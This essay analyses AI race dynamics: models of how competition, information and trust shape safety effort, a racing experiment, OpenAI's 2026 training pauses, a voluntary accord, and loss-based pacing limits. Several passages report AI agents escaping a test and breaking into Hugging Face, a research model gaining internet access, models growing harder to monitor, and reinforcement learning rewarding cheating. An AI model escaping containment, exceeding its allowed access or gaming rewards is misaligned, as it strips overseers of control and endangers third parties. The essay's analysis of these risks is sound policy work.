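If several companies keep their methods secret, each has to make the same discoveries separately. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, and its competitors spent compute finding ways to produce similar ones. Amodei notes that both DeepSeek and American companies have many more chips than they use to train their best-known models, because they need the rest for experiments and failed attempts. Many of those experiments must repeat work that another company has done.

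Competition also divides the compute. Suppose two equal companies split the chips that one company would otherwise have had, and share no methods. Each then has half as much compute for both experiments and training. By the formula, the longest tasks its models can complete are half as long, which puts the best model about seven months behind what the single company would have had. Competition would have to double the total supply of compute to make up for this.

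The loss is smaller if the companies publish everything and never repeat an experiment. Both then benefit from all the experiments, and the split reduces only the size of their training runs. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that better methods multiply the value of compute by about 3.5 each year, which makes methods and larger training runs roughly equally important. In this case, splitting the chips delays progress by about three and a half months, and a 40% increase in total compute would make up for it. The real industry is somewhere between these cases, since companies hide many methods but ideas still spread.

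A single company wouldn't avoid all the waste from repeated effort. Bloomberg attributed Google's slow launches partly to competing interests among several similar projects inside the company. A single company might also put too much effort into one approach, while competitors try different ones. DeepSeek found better ways to run large models efficiently, and Anthropic combined quick answers and long reasoning in one model. Trying different ideas requires some repeated effort, so not all of it is a loss.

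### Did safety-minded companies speed up the field?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Critics argue they had already helped start the race. Several had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and in January 2020 some published a paper showing how predictably language models improved with more data, compute and parameters. In the journalist Karen Hao's account, Dario Amodei pushed to use 10,000 chips at once for GPT-3, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

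These critics have a serious counterfactual argument. Hao reports that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to combine their compute for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, that Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and that large-scale funding in China also followed ChatGPT. If nobody else was willing to spend the money, the people who built GPT-3 may have brought the whole industry forward by years. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. But GPT-3 had led at least one other company, DeepMind, to put more resources into language models before ChatGPT.

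Some of the people involved defended early scaling, arguing that it would make later progress less sudden. If researchers had waited while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, they could have scaled up their models much more abruptly once they began. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later wrote that this effect seemed real and important. Critics reply that using more chips also increases demand, so manufacturers build more of them. The argument therefore depends on how much of today's chip supply would exist if companies hadn't started buying so early.

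In 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up the field. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after competitors' public models had come closer to it. Amodei has also argued that a safety-minded company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its precautions. This argument can hold even if Anthropic sped up the field, as long as the safety benefits are larger than the harm from going faster.

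When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people worried about AI safety argued again about whether competition speeds up the technology. Some feared that OpenAI would respond by releasing its next model sooner. Others doubted that OpenAI would cut short the training of a model meant to beat Claude 3, and thought it would have to save time on safety testing or product development instead. In that case, Claude 3's release might have made AI less safe without making it more capable. The release could still speed up the technology by attracting money or by giving competitors hints about Anthropic's methods. One participant guessed that such hints might make advanced AI arrive three months sooner at worst.

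OpenAI released GPT-4o about ten weeks after Claude 3 came out, too little time to plan and train a new frontier model in response. Claude 3 may still have influenced OpenAI's budget later. But every leading company was already spending heavily on language models by then, so another strong competitor probably affected spending less than GPT-3 or ChatGPT had.

Anthropic's direct effect on the pace of progress is easier to estimate now that it has the top-ranked model. Without Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model would be OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the frontier would be six or seven weeks behind where it is now. Anthropic's total effect could be much larger only if it influenced other companies' budgets or research plans, or if they copied its methods. The effect could also be smaller, because without Anthropic, many of its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and improved the models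 there.

Anthropic can no longer defend itself by saying that it only follows the public frontier, because it now leads it. Its best remaining defence is its effect on safety, which depends on whether competitors adopt stronger precautions because of Anthropic.

### How could a study separate the causes?

Researchers could compare what companies did before and after a rival's release surprised them. They would need quarterly figures on research spending, hiring and compute per project, not just launch dates. ChatGPT would be a better case than o1, because newspapers had reported on OpenAI's reasoning work two months before o1 came out, so competitors could already have started to respond.

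The study would compare similar companies whose products the release did and did not threaten. Suppose the threatened companies increase their research compute by 40% over the next year and the others by 25%. The threatened companies then have 12% more compute than if they had increased it at the others' rate (1.40/1.25). If task length still scales with compute as it did before, the extra compute is worth about five weeks of progress.

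To check the method, researchers could repeat it with releases that everyone expected, where the jump should be smaller, and with random dates, where there should be no jump. Company records could also show whether o1 affected Google's spending on reasoning models. If that spending was already rising quickly in the summer of 2024 and kept to the same trend, o1 probably had little effect on it. A sharp increase in October would suggest that o1 contributed to it.

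Even a sharp increase in Google's spending after o1 could mean that o1 gave Google useful information, not that Google feared losing customers. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how companies respond to a rival's product and to an equally important university result, which shows that a method works but doesn't take anyone's customers. If companies increase their spending just as much after the university result, the discovery matters more than the competition.

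The years before ChatGPT give a crude version of this comparison. OpenAI published the evidence for scaling in 2020, and anybody at Google could read it, but Google's leaders made their big changes only after a competitor had a popular product. That suggests technical information alone wasn't enough. But besides threatening Google, ChatGPT showed that hundreds of millions of people might want a chatbot, which could have persuaded Google to invest even if the discovery had come from a company that posed no threat.

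## Can the leader slow down without losing its place?

If competition makes companies hurry, the company with the longest lead should find it easiest to slow down. A company that is three months ahead could spend two of those months testing its model for safety and still release it first.

"Pacing" means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI models advance, alone or by agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) says the standard objection from inside the industry is that a leader who expects a rival to overtake it will never feel able to use its lead to slow down. The leader doesn't know exactly how long its lead is, because its rivals keep their best models private. If it guesses three months and the lead is actually three weeks, it will lose first place by delaying for two months.

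### How much safety can a lead buy?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the two-team case, each team has a capability *c* between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the higher *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster and both teams get nothing. A team earns 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if its rival does, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

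Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. That earns it about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, and the leader's best choice is

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

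If *e* is 1, so that losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster, the leader uses its entire lead for safety. A lead of 0.6 gives a 60% chance of a safe AI, and a lead of 0.1 gives only 10%. If *e* is one half, the same leads give twice the chance of a safe AI, up to 100%, because the follower would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one. The leader in this model therefore does use its lead for safety, and the danger comes from leads that are too short.

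The model also has a surprising result about information. The next table uses μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level they choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 1 | 0% |
| Their own capability | Half their capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader's equals its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

Knowing a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely on average, especially when the teams are close, because a team that knows its rival is just ahead can win the race by cutting safety slightly. A team that doesn't know how its progress compares with its rival's gains little by cutting safety, since the rival is probably far ahead or far behind.

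Each team in this model chooses once and never sees what the other chose. Real companies can watch their rivals for months and change their minds, so they might be able to stop together.

### When would both companies stop?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving their technology until they quit for good. A company that quits can still sell what it has built, though its rival's progress reduces its profits. The risk of a disaster that wipes out both companies lasts until both have quit.

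A company wants to continue as long as its profits grow faster than the risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard. In one of their examples, each company's prize grows at a rate β as its technology improves, and γ measures how strongly customers favour whichever company is ahead. For two companies that are level, the growth rate is β + γ/2. If the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, they stop no later than

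*t* = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

With time in years and β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, both companies stop after about three and a half years. If customers didn't care who was ahead, they would stop after one year. Competition makes the companies take much more risk, but they still stop eventually.

If the hazard never grows, a low one is worse in the long run than a high one. With the same β and γ, a hazard above 0.8 a year makes both companies stop immediately. Below 0.3 a year, neither ever stops, because each step is worth the risk to the company that takes it. Even a hazard of 0.1 a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster within ten years.

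The analysis so far assumes that each company sees immediately when the other stops. But companies that train models in private can hide whether they have stopped, so a company that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival notices and follows. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news of a stop travels slowly enough, both companies may race forever, even at a hazard that would otherwise make them stop. In their numerical example, however, the news would have to take 15 years on average to reach the rival, which would surely notice sooner.

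Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival would ever stop, whatever happens. Using Fudenberg and Koh's example numbers, in which the hazard is 1 a year:

- If news takes two years on average, both companies may stop immediately, though they may also race forever.
- If it takes 15 months, neither company ever stops.
- If it takes less than about ten months, an endless race is no longer certain, and it becomes less likely as trust grows.

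Faster news has two opposing effects. A company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which tempts both companies to wait. But stopping first also becomes more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. When news is moderately fast, the temptation to wait is stronger.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that information was dangerous, because a company that learns a rival is close behind is encouraged to cut back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that information can help, since a company has a reason to stop when it learns that a rival has stopped. An agreement would therefore work best if it let companies check that their rivals were keeping to it without revealing how good their models were.

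### How much of the hurry comes from competition?

Gan's model divides the pressure to race into parts. It covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their compute to use to make AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three.

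Let *N* be the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate (how much they prefer money now to money later), π the share of the industry's value that goes to whoever wins, and κ how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning. A company accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With Gan's numbers, this is 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 and the contest for the prize for 7.5. The other 0.5 arises because each company counts only its own third of the damage its speed could cause. If the companies decided together, they would accept a delay that lowered the hazard by as little as 0.25 points, since somebody would win the prize anyway.

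| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |

How much of the 69-point gap in risk between racing and a common rule comes from the contest depends on what Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points. If each company first has to count all of the damage its own research could do, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 27 points. The contest's share averages 65% over both orders, or 44% if the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%.

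Nobody has measured these quantities. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research and chose κ to produce that result, so the 7.5 points are whatever was left over after the other two parts. The model also leaves out the money that companies earn from customers during the takeoff.

If one company alone cuts its research to almost nothing, as it would under the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. It is still a large reduction, but the company that slowed down would almost certainly lose the prize.

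Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no company could get ahead by hurrying. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some results private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

### Do people take more risks when they are behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests part of this reasoning on 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who got furthest won 100 units.

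A winner could lose everything in a "setback". The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose unsafe, and proportionally lower for players who chose unsafe less often. Two players who always chose safe would expect 59 units each. A player who always chose unsafe against an opponent who always chose safe would expect about 109 units in the 10% group, 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group.

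The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who generally avoid risk would choose safe more often. Neither prediction held. People chose unsafe often in all three groups, and almost equally often in the two riskier ones.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Their odds of choosing it rose by a factor of about 1.8, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, which would turn a 50% chance into 43%.

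The effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The evidence that players respond to an opponent's unsafe choice is much stronger.

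In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had no part in the decision. That should make companies less careful than the players if they care mainly about their own losses. But companies, unlike the players, have months to think and can talk to their rivals.

### OpenAI stops twice

In August 2026, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to slow automated AI development deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, and Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

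OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development because its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios reported. The pause, which OpenAI announced on August 18, covered some reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, it acknowledged that its models were becoming harder to monitor, but these concerns didn't delay the release, according to *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026).

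In the second, more extensive pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, gives these dates and says frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

Between the two pauses, people at the companies asked for someone to slow everyone down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Two days later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

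On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Bensinger and Seetharaman report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar calls. In January, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

The American government didn't want a slowdown. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on September 8 that America couldn't stop because China would keep going. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Bessent was describing a rival that never stops, and it makes no sense to stop first against such a rival.

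There were also reasons to doubt the companies' appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public within months, at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion, which gave them a strong reason to keep releasing models. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still fight a law it considers badly written or that binds only some companies.

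### Did OpenAI lose ground?

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on November 30 that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The rankings are consistent with this. OpenAI's best public model was slightly ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's general index before the pause, but three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

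The pause probably explains only part of those three points. OpenAI gained five points in the 75 days between its two releases. If it made no progress during the 11-day pause, it gained about 0.08 points on each of the other days and lost a little under one point by pausing. Adding the two weeks in August brings the loss to about two points, but this is an overestimate because OpenAI stopped only some of its reinforcement learning then. Anthropic would probably have come out ahead in November even if OpenAI had not paused either time.

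Even this may overstate how far a pause sets a company back. During a pause in training, researchers can analyse old experiments and write code, and OpenAI's data centres could serve more customers. Outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was in training in September or had finished before the pause, so its release date is weak evidence either way.

A day's pause now means giving up more progress than it used to. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models (their average error in predicting text) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. At the new pace, loss falls as much in 11 days as it did in 78 days at the old one.

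How much an 11-day pause matters depends on who is behind. OpenAI trailed Anthropic by six or seven weeks in November, so 11 days were about a quarter of Anthropic's lead. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December, and the American government estimated that an earlier Chinese model was eight months behind. An 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of a three-month lead and a twentieth of an eight-month one.

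Bessent's argument therefore doesn't rule out short pauses. American companies could all stop for several weeks and still be ahead of China. A six-month pause would be a much bigger risk, though Chinese companies might slow down too, because they make part of their progress by copying American models and would have no new ones to copy. No pause so far has been long enough to show whether China would continue, slow down or stop.

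Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much delay lowers a company's chance of winning the prize against its closest rivals. Three equal companies each have a 33.3% chance. A company that falls 11 days behind the other two has a 32.7% chance, and one that falls a year behind has a 17% chance. If the prize depends on arrival dates as weakly as in this model, one short pause barely matters, but many small delays could add up. If two companies each need 60 days for every new generation of AI models and one of them adds a 14-day wait each time, it is 84 days behind after six generations.

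Anthropic's wait before using a new model in its own research should set that research back by much less than 14 days each time, because its staff can keep using older models in the meantime.

### Is slowing down worth it?

Noahpinion finds three claims behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be very dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. People can reject any one of them. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed supports the first claim, though people at Anthropic still make the most important research decisions. The incidents at OpenAI support the second claim, but they are weaker evidence for the third because OpenAI could have improved its containment without slowing its research.

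An agreement to slow down also needs somebody to decide how fast is too fast. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz accepts that there are good reasons to worry about giving any group that power. But he thinks people who expect very rapid progress have to accept giving it to someone and work out how to do that well, because humans can't otherwise stay in control. He also thinks many opponents of the letter want AI to go "fast" but imagine a much slower future than the one the letter's supporters worry about. If he is right, the two sides disagree partly about how fast AI will progress.

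Pacing might even speed up progress in the long run. Rao (2026) sums up this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For example, pacing could prevent an accident that would lead to a much longer stop. Suppose rushing carries a 20% chance of an accident, after which governments ban further training for a year. The expected delay is 2.4 months, so two months of extra care would save time on average if they removed the risk completely, but lose time if they removed only half of it.

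This argument works best for the industry as a whole. The company that takes extra care bears the whole burden, but a ban after a rival's accident would probably stop every company, including the careful one. A single leader therefore has too little reason to slow down, even if slowing down would get everybody better AI sooner.

### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the results.

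The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Its text suggests that turning the steps into law may make sense later, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects it to have no effect on the race, since each company still gains as much from going faster as before.

More safety work could still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, if every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Racing companies offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. If they followed a common speed rule, the risk would be 4% with the same safety effort. The model can't show whether the accord's audits would lead companies to do more safety research.

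### Should companies agree on a maximum capability?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that companies limit their speed by agreeing on "common limits" based on training loss and other measurements. No company would cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a milestone toward that is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

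Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of around 0.70. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured, a model with a loss of 0.76 would reach that level in less than five months, so a limit at 0.70 would soon start to matter.

Limiting loss has one clear advantage over limiting compute, which is that better pre-training methods show up directly in the loss. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company could therefore keep improving its models under a compute limit.

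Companies can't easily compare their losses. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and the usual score is the average loss per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a total loss of 1.05 per word. A model that uses 1.4 tokens per word scores 0.75, and one that uses 1.75 scores 0.60. The second appears to have broken a limit of 0.70 although it is no better than the first. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models on different private code, so Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' loss curves fall but not their levels.

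Kaplan objects mainly that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists his examples, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general ability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 is much more capable. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. Companies that reached the limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, which they can sometimes get by cheating.

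Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model that never expected the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, and so get a worse loss, without being much less useful. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, but they prefer other pacing proposals.

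Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's general ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also place outside evaluators in the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor the one by Altman and Brockman mentions outside checks. That is a serious gap, because a company that secretly broke the limit would gain an advantage over everyone who kept to it. Publishing the curves also has a drawback, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, close competitors are less careful when they know where their rivals stand.

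Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another problem that Anthropic raised. Companies can keep finding better ways to train models while a limit is in force. If better methods make compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, as Whitfill and his co-authors estimate, a company that waits six months can then start a training run with nearly twice the effective compute on the same chips. Capability might jump when the limit ends, just when people need time to understand the new models. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.
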